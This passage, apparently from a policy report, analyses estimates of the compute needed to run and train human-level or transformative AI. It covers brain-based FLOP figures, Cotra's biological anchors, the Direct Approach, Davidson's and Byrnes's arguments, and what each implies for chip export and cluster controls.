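Less cautious inputs to the mechanistic method give a lower estimate. The figure of 1e15 synapses partly reflects a tendency to assume that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and have few synapses each, so 1e14 is the better guess. The energy evidence favours a firing rate of 0.1 spikes per second over 1. With these inputs, and some allowance for uncertainty in the rate, the brain's synapses receive between 1e13 and 1e14 spikes per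 second in total.

One FLOP per spike may also be plenty. Engineers can reproduce a chip's calculations by treating each transistor as a simple switch, even though its physics is extremely complicated. A neuron's chemistry is extremely complicated too, but much of what its branches contribute might similarly amount to a few logical steps, such as firing only if two inputs arrive together. At one FLOP per spike, the synapses need at most 1e14 FLOP/s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reaches about 8e13 FLOP/s.

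The 1e14 figure may also be generous because imitating neurons one by one may be wasteful. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning method could write it directly for a chip, which might cut the computation by a factor of 100 or more. Some of the brain's work, such as smell, is also irrelevant to science or engineering.

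The factor of 100 is a guess, and the argument depends on it more than it first appears to. The total for synapses alone is at most 1e14 FLOP/s even without that saving. But for firing decisions, even the fairly simple Izhikevich model takes about 1e15 FLOP/s in Carlsmith's table, more than ten times what the gaming card can do. So the lower estimate holds only if very crude models of neurons are enough, if a computer can skip the time steps in which nothing happens, or if the right algorithm doesn't need simulated neurons.

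Graphics chips are also badly suited to the brain's way of computing. They reach their advertised speed when they multiply full grids of numbers, but the brain has only a small fraction of the possible connections between its neurons, and most of those are inactive at any moment. A graphics chip simulating the brain would therefore mostly multiply by zero. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has written at length on the physics of the brain, allows for this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. He too puts the brain at about 1e14 synaptic operations per second, but equates them with perhaps 1e16 FLOP/s on graphics chips, which would take ten H100s or about 120 gaming cards.

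### Memory

To match the brain, a computer needs enough memory to hold what the brain stores and enough bandwidth to retrieve it in time, as well as enough arithmetic. Estimates of how much the brain stores differ by a factor of a thousand.

The low estimate compares people with language models. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex holds knowledge that a language model also has, such as vocabulary and facts about the world. GPT-3 would probably fit into about 100 gigabytes after compression, and it might hold 100 times as much of this knowledge as any one person. If so, a tenth of the cortex holds about 1 gigabyte, and the whole cortex holds about 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 gigabytes.

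Ten gigabytes looks too low as a ceiling on human memory, given how much some people have memorised. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Compressed as English text, they might take up about 3 gigabytes, but he also memorised material that is harder to compress, such as telephone directories. A ceiling of 100 gigabytes is safer. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 10 gigabytes would fit on one card, while 100 would need several cards or slower storage elsewhere in the computer. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes per second, which is fast enough to go through 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second, or 100 gigabytes ten times. Human thought probably requires less than that, because most memories seem to stay inactive until something prompts them.

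Cannell instead estimates the brain's storage capacity from its synapses, at about 10,000 gigabytes. By his figures, a high-end graphics chip holds 100 gigabytes and can fetch about 1e12 numbers per second. Storing the brain's connections would therefore take 100 chips, as would fetching 1e14 of them each second. He estimates that training such a system would take around 1,000 graphics chips, because of memory limits rather than arithmetic.

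He accepts that the useful information in a brain may be much smaller than its capacity, but argues that storing information compactly requires more computation. A language model stores its knowledge compactly and has to use most or all of its parameters for every word, while the brain spreads its knowledge over a vast number of synapses and uses only a few of them at a time. On this view, compressing the brain's knowledge into 10 gigabytes would sharply increase the number of operations.

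A rough comparison with GPT-3 gives no sign that the brain's bulky storage saves computation. If it did, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. At 2 FLOP per parameter, GPT-3 needs about 3.5e11 FLOP to produce one token. A thought might take a third of a second, and in that time a tenth of a cortex that runs at 1e14 FLOP/s would perform about 3e12 FLOP, roughly ten times as much. The comparison is loose, since a token is hardly a thought and GPT-3 was much less capable than a person.

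Spare capacity probably matters more for learning than for using what has been learned. A brain that is still learning how the world works has to keep track of many possible explanations, most of them wrong, until it has enough evidence to choose between them. It could then discard the rest. Similarly, AI developers can train a large model and then compress it into a smaller one that performs nearly as well. That would make Cannell's figure of a thousand chips more plausible for training a brain-like system than for running a trained copy. A system that kept learning while it worked would fall somewhere in between.

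The dispute matters for control because 1,000 chips would need a dedicated room, whereas a gaming card fits in a bedroom. At the power use of H100 servers, the 1,000 chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts before cooling.

### Whether the brain is near the physical limits

Cannell argues more broadly that the brain is already about as efficient as a practical machine can be. He is arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argues that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, and that people could therefore build a much more efficient mind.

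Cannell assumes that the brain performs 1e14 synaptic operations per second on about 10 watts, or 1e-13 joules per operation. A million-fold improvement in energy efficiency would reduce this to 1e-19 joules. That is still about thirty times the Landauer minimum for erasing a single bit, but he argues that reliably doing a synapse's work takes more than 1e-19 joules. Computers that erase almost no bits could in theory use less energy, but they would be larger, slower or more prone to errors. He therefore thinks the brain is close to a Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which no quality can improve unless another gets worse.

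If he is right, an AI system could not become vastly more capable within days by redesigning itself, because better hardware would not provide the orders-of-magnitude improvement it would need. He doubts that better software would either. Evolution arrived at similar neural circuits in several separate lineages, and AI researchers later found much the same solution, which suggests to him that there is no radically better one to find. Running a human-level system would then require some minimum amount of compute, but he estimates this at only around a hundred graphics chips, far fewer than a frontier data centre contains.

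One reply is that energy is the wrong thing to measure. A machine that needed 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage in many countries. Cannell largely agrees, except in the case of robots, which have to carry their power supply. He expects a shortage of chips long before a shortage of electricity.

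A more damaging objection is that the brain may perform its particular operations efficiently even if those operations are an inefficient way to think. Similarly, a badly designed program can run on an energy-efficient chip. Researchers can often remove a large share of an artificial network's connections without changing its behaviour much, and the same may be true of the brain. The brain also uses some of its energy to move signals along nerve fibres rather than to compute. Carlsmith adds that evolution had to work with slow, unreliable cells that grow from a small genome, and could never start from scratch. He thinks these constraints point to lower compute figures.

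Yudkowsky also argues that a chip's speed could let it do the brain's work in fewer operations. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in the same time. Some problems take far fewer operations in total when each step can use the result of the last. Cannell answers that a program that takes one step at a time leaves almost all of a modern chip's nearly 100 billion transistors idle. This is a strong point about how to get the most from a chip, but it does not rule out shortcuts in thinking that depend on long sequences of steps.

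How hard a task is for people may be a poor guide to how much computation it needs. In chess, for example, programs with networks much smaller than an insect's brain play better than any human. Cannell attributes this to board games being tiny, perfectly predictable worlds in which most of a large brain is wasted. Science deals with a far more complicated world and surely makes better use of a brain, but nobody knows how much better.

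### What the brain figure bounds

The brain figure is evidence only about the compute needed to run a system, and training can take far more. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 1e10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Estimating training compute from the brain figure requires an assumption about how much experience the system needs, such as a human lifetime's worth or the whole of evolution.

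The figure is a speed that is enough with the right software, but engineers may not find software as good as the brain's, so it doesn't predict what they will build. If they miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of computation, they could make up for it with scale, and their system would need much more hardware than a brain-based estimate suggests. Forecasters seem to expect something like this. In 2023, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level system five years after its first demonstration would take 3e17 FLOP/s, the full speed of about 300 H100s.

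## Estimates of the compute needed to train transformative AI

Estimating R from the brain's speed requires deciding how much experience an AI system needs before it can match a person. One human lifetime and the whole of animal evolution are both defensible answers, but they differ by 17 orders of magnitude. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra worked out six answers and gave each a probability. The report became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

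Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, at about 30% a year instead of 3%. She expected such a system either to take over a wide range of jobs or to speed up research on other powerful technologies. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, uses the term for AI that can automate everything people do to advance science and technology. Neither definition includes catastrophe, so a transformative system could be safe. A specialised biological tool could also be dangerous without being transformative. The estimates are most relevant to systems that automate research.

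Each estimate also depends on the algorithms available when it was made. Cotra estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, plus a few years of design work. Any comparison of her figures with today's training runs must therefore account for better algorithms. If the requirement has fallen threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for pre-training, it is about 700 times lower after six years.

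### A human lifetime

The smallest anchor is the computation that a brain performs between birth and its most productive years. Cotra assumes a brain speed of 1e15 FLOP/s and a period of about 32 years:

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed would give anything from 1e22 to 1e26.

Cotra doubts that 1e24 FLOP would be enough with 2020 methods, because neural networks need far more data than people do. GPT-3 read about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, practised for about 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also inherit useful knowledge, such as what a face looks like, that a network would have to learn. Engineers also tend to do badly when they imitate nature. By one rough comparison, an artificial version of a natural object costs 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra therefore puts the median requirement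 a thousand times higher, at 1e27 FLOP, and admits that the adjustment is somewhat arbitrary.

AlphaStar, the largest training run of 2019, used about 1e23 FLOP and cost only around $1 million. Cotra argues that if a somewhat larger run could have produced a transformative model, some company would probably have paid for it. She therefore rules out everything below 1e23 FLOP and reduces the probability of values between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions for larger values. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 1e28 FLOP. She gives the anchor a weight of only 5%.

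If the literal figure of 1e24 FLOP were right, chip controls could do very little. A hundred H100s at 40% utilisation would finish the run in about 290 days. The run would also fall below current legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law on frontier models applies above 1e26. Cotra's median of 1e28 is less alarming, but six years of improvement would reduce it to about 1.4e25, which many companies can now afford.

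### A neural network the size of a brain

Cotra gives a combined weight of 65% to three estimates that imagine scaling up an ordinary neural network until it performs about as much computation as a brain. They all use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the work that corresponds to one second of a person's thought. P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train them, and H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

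Cotra assumes that human engineers will do somewhat worse than evolution, so she sets F at 1e16 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain. To find P, she notes that typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and that 0.1 to 10 runs per second would match the speed at which humans read and react. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She takes K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 from experiments on smaller networks, so the model needs about 6.5e14 data points.

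H, the effective horizon length, is her biggest source of uncertainty. It is roughly how long a model has to act before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, but a model that runs a company might have to wait years. Cotra divides the possibilities into three ranges:

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
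|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 1e38 | 15% |

Multiplying the central values for the short horizon gives 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP. Cotra's medians are 2 to 20 times lower than such products because she uses a probability distribution for each input.

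The case for long horizons is that developers would have to train a transformative model to be a good learner, and each test of its learning might take months. Cotra thought in 2020 that such a model would need to learn new skills quickly, and that the standard training algorithm learns too slowly to provide this ability directly. Evolution presumably selected for learning in a similar way, since an animal's ability to learn affected how many offspring it had over its lifetime.

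Cotra also lists ways to shorten the horizon. People can immediately reward a model for behaviour they expect to have good results later. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some skills carry over from short tasks to long ones, and a model may do well enough without mastering the long-range skills. OpenAI's Dota system trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although games last about twenty, and it beat people largely because its excellent short-range tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

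One of her calculations shows how much the mix of skills affects the compute requirement. It assumes that horizons range from one second to 32 years, and that a fraction q of the data trains the skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of what remains trains the next shortest, and so on. Nobody knows the right value of q, but lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which multiplies the compute requirement by about 150,000.

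Chip controls would be most useful if the short-horizon estimate is right. Adjusted for six years of better algorithms, its median is about 1.4e28 FLOP, roughly ten times the likely size of the largest training run so far. The biggest companies could soon reach that, while an outsider limited to 1e24 FLOP would be four orders of magnitude short. At the rates used earlier, with R falling threefold and U growing 1.4 times each year, the outsider would need more than six years to catch up.

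The medium-horizon requirement would now be about 4e31 FLOP, which is still more than any developer can manage. The requirement is falling, and if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach it in about four years. Reaching the long-horizon requirement would take about seven years, but a single run would then cost trillions of dollars, several thousand times as much as today's largest, and spending would probably stop growing well before that. In both cases, a cap on the largest runs could delay transformative AI, but controls on smaller clusters would add nothing for now.

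### The genome and evolution

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes that contain instructions for growing brains, rather than through all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 7.5e8 bytes. Cotra therefore sets the parameter count P at 7.5e8 and lets the horizon H range from one year to 32 years. The median estimate is 3e33 FLOP, and she gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

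But nobody in 2020 knew how to build such a compact model. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per second, whereas in ordinary networks it controls very few. Cotra also compares the anchor with evidence from animals. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so the anchor implies that a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain could have been trained to master each new video game within an hour, at a cost of $2 million to $3 million. Researchers had tried various ways to achieve this kind of learning and failed. By her formula, an ordinary network of that size would have cost about $200 million to train, which would explain their failure.

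She finds a second reading more plausible, in which developers would train an ordinary large network and the genome's size would indicate how much of the data needs a long horizon. The difference matters for control because the compact model would be far smaller than the ordinary network. It would be very hard to train, but it would fit on a memory stick, and anyone who stole it would need only about ten H100s to run it.

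The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal's nervous system since the first neurons appeared:

1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The second number comes from nematodes, which are tiny worms. About 1e21 of them are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. All living humans together perform about as much, but there were far fewer humans for most of history.

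Researchers could surely use computation more efficiently than evolution did. The size of animal populations depends on food and space, and nothing adjusts it to save computation. Luck also affects which animals survive, so natural selection is a noisy test of ability. Cotra nevertheless does not lower her estimate for this, partly to offset computation she may have missed. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar played a complicated game well. She gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10%, and another 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low.

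No foreseeable training run comes near 1e41 FLOP. Even a requirement 700 times smaller, about 1.4e38 FLOP, would keep a data centre with 700,000 H100s busy for longer than the universe has existed. If training transformative AI took that much compute, there would be no such training runs for chip controls to prevent.

### The combined estimate and its revision

With these weights, the middle of the overall distribution fell near the medium horizon, at very roughly 3e34 FLOP. Combined with forecasts of spending and hardware, this distribution gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

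Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses and assumed that one is roughly right. This "ecumenical" approach was the main target of the economist David Roodman's criticism when he reviewed a draft, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. An alternative is to treat the estimates as imprecise measurements of a single quantity and give more weight to the precise ones, which produces a narrower distribution around the middle. That makes sense when all the measurements could be slightly off, but the lifetime and evolution anchors rest on different assumptions about what kind of process creates intelligence. Averaging them would hide the low values that matter most for chip controls.

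Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She had previously pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially in science. Her main reason for the update was that she now thought a system that could automate most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. Such a system could be smaller. It also might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

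She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, "GPT-N", in which developers simply scale a language model up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon, H, is about one second instead of 32. The compute estimate is proportional to H, so her earlier median of 1e31 FLOP would fall to about 3e29. Six more years of threefold improvement a year would lower that to about 4e26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. On this anchor, the largest companies are already training at the required scale, but outsiders with 1e24 FLOP would still need about 400 times as much compute.

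One new finding, however, suggested that training would take more compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that the most efficient amount of training data grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grows with their 0.8th power. If the two rules agree for a model with 1e11 parameters, the new rule gives five times as much data for a model with 3e14 parameters.

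A discovery about how to train models more efficiently raises Cotra's estimate of the compute needed only because she fixes the model's size in advance from the size of a brain. A reader objected in the comments on her post that the discovery should not raise the requirement, since developers could always keep using the old training method. Another reader suggested that brains may be larger than they need to be. An animal cannot easily get more experience, because that would take a longer life, so evolution may have enlarged the brain instead. AI developers can use more data, so a network much smaller than a brain might do equally well. If so, the brain's computing speed is a poor starting point for the whole calculation.

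### Bounds and predictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that the compute needed to train transformative AI cannot be estimated from biology. He makes his case through imagined conversations. The first is about Hans Moravec, who used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 1e13 operations per second. In 1988 Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

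Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AI depends on how much compute people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first on a graph. The third is R as a function of the methods available, and Yudkowsky argues that "we know almost nothing" about this function.

The number of operations the brain uses does not constrain how many a human-level AI would need, because the brain works slowly and in parallel while chips can take many fast steps in sequence. Yudkowsky points out that a spreadsheet running on hardware as slow as neurons might need a billion processors, but that would not mean its arithmetic inherently requires a lot of computation. He concludes that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, while someone who did not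 could need far more.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answers that most of this criticism is aimed at assumptions Cotra did not make. Her calculation estimates how much compute 2020 methods would need if nobody found anything better, without assuming that transformative AI will come from those methods. He develops the point in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics have raised. On this view, the anchors give a rough latest date, which a better method would bring forward, and they are compatible with separate reasons to expect AI sooner.

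Yudkowsky anticipates this defence. He argues that if new methods will beat scaled-up networks, the estimate is predictably too high and is little help in forecasting when AI will arrive. But if human ignorance wastes more compute than evolution's inefficiency did, the estimate is not even an upper bound. A reader of Astral Codex Ten took the second possibility further and argued that AI still needs conceptual breakthroughs, which would make Cotra's dates too early.

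Karnofsky's defence works if the question is whether transformative AI could plausibly arrive this century. Cotra needs only about 90% confidence that some anchor is high enough, and the record of neural networks since 2020 has made that easier to believe. The defence is much less useful to a government that wants to know whether hidden clusters are too small to be dangerous, because the government needs a lower bound on R and the anchors are amounts that might be sufficient. Even the lifetime anchor sets no minimum, since a design better than the brain could learn with less computation. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a bigger problem for chip controls than for Cotra's forecast of dates.

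### Estimates from language models

In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI start from the measured behaviour of language models instead of the brain. They argue that if a model can write research papers that even a very good judge cannot distinguish from those of human scientists, it can do the intellectual work that goes into such papers. A scaling law predicts how much compute training such a model would take.

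The loss in excess of the scaling law's floor measures how far the model's predictions are from the true pattern of human text. It is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, one who knows both patterns perfectly. To tell them apart with 95% confidence, the judge needs about

k = 2.65 / excess loss

tokens. Gundlach and colleagues apply the same rule to the gap between two models. In their scaling law the excess loss is 1070 × C^(−0.155), so the compute needed to keep the judge uncertain for k tokens is

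C = (404 × k)^6.45

| Length of text (tokens) | Compute to pass an ideal judge (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 5e29 |
| 1,000 | 1.5e36 |
| 10,000, about a research paper | 4e42 |

Text ten times longer takes nearly three million times as much compute. Real judges are not ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people need more text than an ideal judge to notice the same difference. Training a model to write a 10,000-token paper takes 1.5e36 FLOP if people need ten times as much text, and 5e29 if they need a hundred times as much. The first figure is far beyond any foreseeable training run, while better algorithms could soon bring the second within a large company's reach. The method replaces uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about how perceptive people are, and its estimates are extremely sensitive to that assumption.

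Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper bound, since a model can do a task well even if its style shows that it isn't human. Today's models suggest that the bound is loose. At 1e27 FLOP, the formula implies that an ideal judge would need about 38 tokens to tell the model's text from a human's, and counting better algorithms as 700 times more compute raises this only to about 100. Current models write working programs far longer than that.

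This estimate may not be an upper bound for science, though. A published paper leaves out most of the failed attempts and laboratory skill behind it. A model could also match human writing almost everywhere and still miss the rare insight that makes a discovery possible.

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI takeoff in 2023. His best guess was that training AI that could do all cognitive work would take 1e36 FLOP with 2020 methods. He guessed that AI that could do 20% of this work would need about four orders of magnitude less, or 1e32 FLOP. He defines takeoff as the period between the two. If both requirements have fallen 700-fold since 2020, they are now about 1.4e33 FLOP for all cognitive work and 1.4e29 FLOP for 20% of it.

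Davidson relied heavily on Cotra's anchors for this figure, so its similarity to hers is not independent confirmation. His main addition is a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the work of AI research, so algorithms and chips improve faster. This lowers R and raises F, closing the gap between them faster than past trends suggest. The period when AI does only part of the research is therefore important for chip controls, because a government that waits for the full system may find that R has already fallen a long way.

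### What larger models have ruled out

The forecasts can now be checked against several years of evidence. In February 2026, Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten, and found that its assumptions had been much more accurate than its dates. As Cotra expected, AI had improved fairly smoothly and mainly through larger computations. But a median date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible to him.

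He traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at about 30% a year and Epoch AI's data put at about 200%. In 2025, John Crox used these data to assess Davidson's model in detail. He found that effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700. With the corrected rates, the median date in Davidson's model moves from 2043 to 2030.

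The correction changes how fast developers approach the compute requirement, but it does not test the requirement itself. The new date matches what many people in the field expect, but their expectation is also a forecast. Astral Codex Ten notes that the choice of anchor barely affects the median date, because the high and low anchors cancel out. They do not cancel out for chip controls, because a 10% chance that nobody can build a dangerous system does not offset a 5% chance that outsiders can.

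Cotra's economic argument can now be repeated with much larger models. Training runs of 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP, with algorithms 700 times more efficient than in 2020, are equivalent to 3.6e29 to 7e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. These runs are well above the lifetime anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP, and none has made the economy grow ten times faster, so more than half of that anchor's remaining probability should be removed. The lower part of the short-horizon range also becomes less likely, although its median is still 14 to 28 times higher than these runs. The GPT-N anchor is the hardest to judge, because the largest runs have only just reached it and a new model needs time to affect the economy.

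The abilities of current models also count against the highest anchors. By Cotra's figures, even the equivalent of 7e29 FLOP is less than a day of evolution. If AI progress had to retrace evolution using anything like the same amount of compute, these models should be no more capable than very primitive animals, yet they can write software and do mathematics. This is strong evidence against the evolution anchor as a best guess, although the models learn from text written by people and so benefit from what evolution and human culture have already produced. That shortcut may be less useful for work that nobody has yet written about.

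The horizon in Cotra's formula is the delay before training feedback arrives, which can be much shorter than the tasks the finished model performs. Developers trained current models largely by next-word prediction, which gives feedback at once, yet the models can do many tasks that take people hours. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over to longer work, which makes the long-horizon requirement of 1e38 FLOP look less likely and the short-horizon one more likely. Astral Codex Ten considers the "seconds" anchor ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. That argument treats the horizon as the length of the tasks a model can do, rather than the delay before feedback in training.

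Since 2024, developers have spent much more compute on reinforcement learning, which trains models through whole tasks, where feedback may come only at the end. If further progress depends on longer and longer tasks of this kind, the medium horizon could still be right. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI will have to handle projects of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development.

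Overall, this evidence makes the middle of Cotra's range more likely than either end, as long as developers keep using methods like today's. It is much weaker evidence about the lifetime anchor under a different method. Even if companies fail to build a transformative model with 1e27 FLOP of language-model training, another method might work with 1e24 FLOP, which is roughly what a human brain, with the help of what it inherits, uses to learn to do science.

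## The claim that a different kind of AI would need very little compute

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, defends the idea that another method could succeed with 1e24 FLOP or less. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that one gaming card could eventually train a human-level system from scratch. If so, R would lie so far below U that limits on chips could not stop people from building such a system. He knows this is a minority view, and estimates that more than 95% of people who work on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

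### From the cortex to the gaming card

Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, which he regards as more or less a single learning algorithm. The cortex begins in a random state and repeats the same six-layered circuit about 100 million times. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Someone who takes up industrial design can use their existing brain to work out what to do. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which a programmer could in principle write down.

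Byrnes thinks language models lack this core. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but offers little guidance beyond what people already know. Children can manage without examples to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language around them created their own sign language. Byrnes predicts that language models will never be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. When a reader asked whether he would still expect this after 25 more years of progress, he said yes. He states the prediction as a belief and does not argue for it in the essay.

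Byrnes expects someone to find the missing method in "probably 5 to 25 years", perhaps while working on small models that attract little attention. Once the method does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes compares his imagined system to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human, but little additional work to go well beyond it.

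In the last step of the argument, Byrnes estimates compute from the brain, because he thinks today's scaling laws are no evidence about a very different method. A scaling law holds for one kind of algorithm, and experiments in 2020 already found different curves for two kinds of language model. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that one gaming computer with an RTX 4090 could run a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures assume that researchers know the method and have spent a few years refining it. They cover only running the system, and for training he offers a guess without a probability.

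If the guess is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence once the method became known. Byrnes thinks that knowing where the large data centres are and what they compute would then help governments only marginally. Governments could try to restrict the research itself, but that would mean policing people who experiment with small models and publish the results online. He considers this too unlikely to be worth discussing.

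Yudkowsky has gone further, saying he would not be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, although coming close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Such a computer performed very roughly 1e8 operations per second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure for the brain. Yudkowsky has also suggested that a superintelligence could write a human-level AI that runs on an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to store what a person needs to know about the world. Yudkowsky gives no calculation for either suggestion, and a method that is centuries away has no bearing on current policy.

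### A lifetime of learning on one card

Byrnes's figures allow a rough test of the training claim. Twenty years is about 6.3e8 seconds, so a brain that runs at 1e14 FLOP/s performs about 6e22 FLOP by the age of 20. An RTX 4090 at 40% utilisation reaches about 3.3e13 FLOP/s and would take 60 years to perform that many.

The factor of 100 that a programmer might save by not simulating neurons is also Byrnes's, and he says that he gives it without justification. If it applies to learning as well as to thinking, the 60 years shrink to about seven months, which agrees with his remark that training on a single card might take "many months". Elsewhere he describes the requirement as a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022, with GPT-4 as the example. That is a much larger amount:

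| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) | One RTX 4090 | Ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty years of a brain at 1e14 FLOP/s | 6e22 | 60 years | 6 months |
| A thousandth of GPT-4 | 2e22 | 19 years | 2 months |
| Twenty years of a brain, with the factor of 100 | 6e20 | 7 months | 2 days |

The claim about a single gaming card therefore depends almost entirely on a factor that nobody has measured, but the problem for chip controls remains whatever that factor turns out to be. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which he describes as cheap, widely available and "all-but-impossible to track or govern". Ten H100s would perform the full 6e22 FLOP in half a year.

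The assumption that the new method would learn as much from each hour of experience as a person does has much less support, because no existing method comes close. The learning would also have to be much faster. Byrnes expects a training run to take a couple of weeks, which is about 500 times faster than growing up. The speed would come from faster processing, from many copies learning in parallel, and from leaving out the time people spend on things a developer does not care about. Ten H100s can perform only about 5e21 FLOP in two weeks, so this estimate again relies on reducing the compute needed, this time by a factor of about 13. None of these figures include the failed runs that would come before a successful one, and a group that needs half a year per attempt cannot make many attempts.

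Memory is another obstacle. One reader of the essay assumed that a human-level system needs only a trillion parameters, a hundredth of the number of synapses in the brain, and that each parameter takes up two bits. The parameters alone would then fill 250 gigabytes, while the most memory on any gaming card in 2025 was 32 gigabytes. If the reader's count is right, this is a good argument against training on one card, but it matters less for a small cluster, because ten H100s together have 800 gigabytes.

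### Training cost compared with running cost

Byrnes's estimate is so low partly because training a human brain, which takes about 20 years of growing up, uses only about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. The usual assumption for AI is that this ratio is far higher. Karnofsky, in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), calculates that the compute used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

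Karnofsky's ratio comes from Cotra's estimates for a future system, so it is not a measurement. For an existing language model, a training token costs three times as much computation as a token of output, which gives:

ratio = 3 × training tokens / tokens produced in a year

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens that writes ten tokens per second all year has a ratio of about 140,000. That is 7,000 times the human ratio but thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's. In a related comparison in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects the hardware used to train a powerful future model to be able to run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

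The choice of ratio can decide whether chip controls work. Suppose that running a human-level system takes 1e14 FLOP/s, or about 3e21 FLOP for a year of work:

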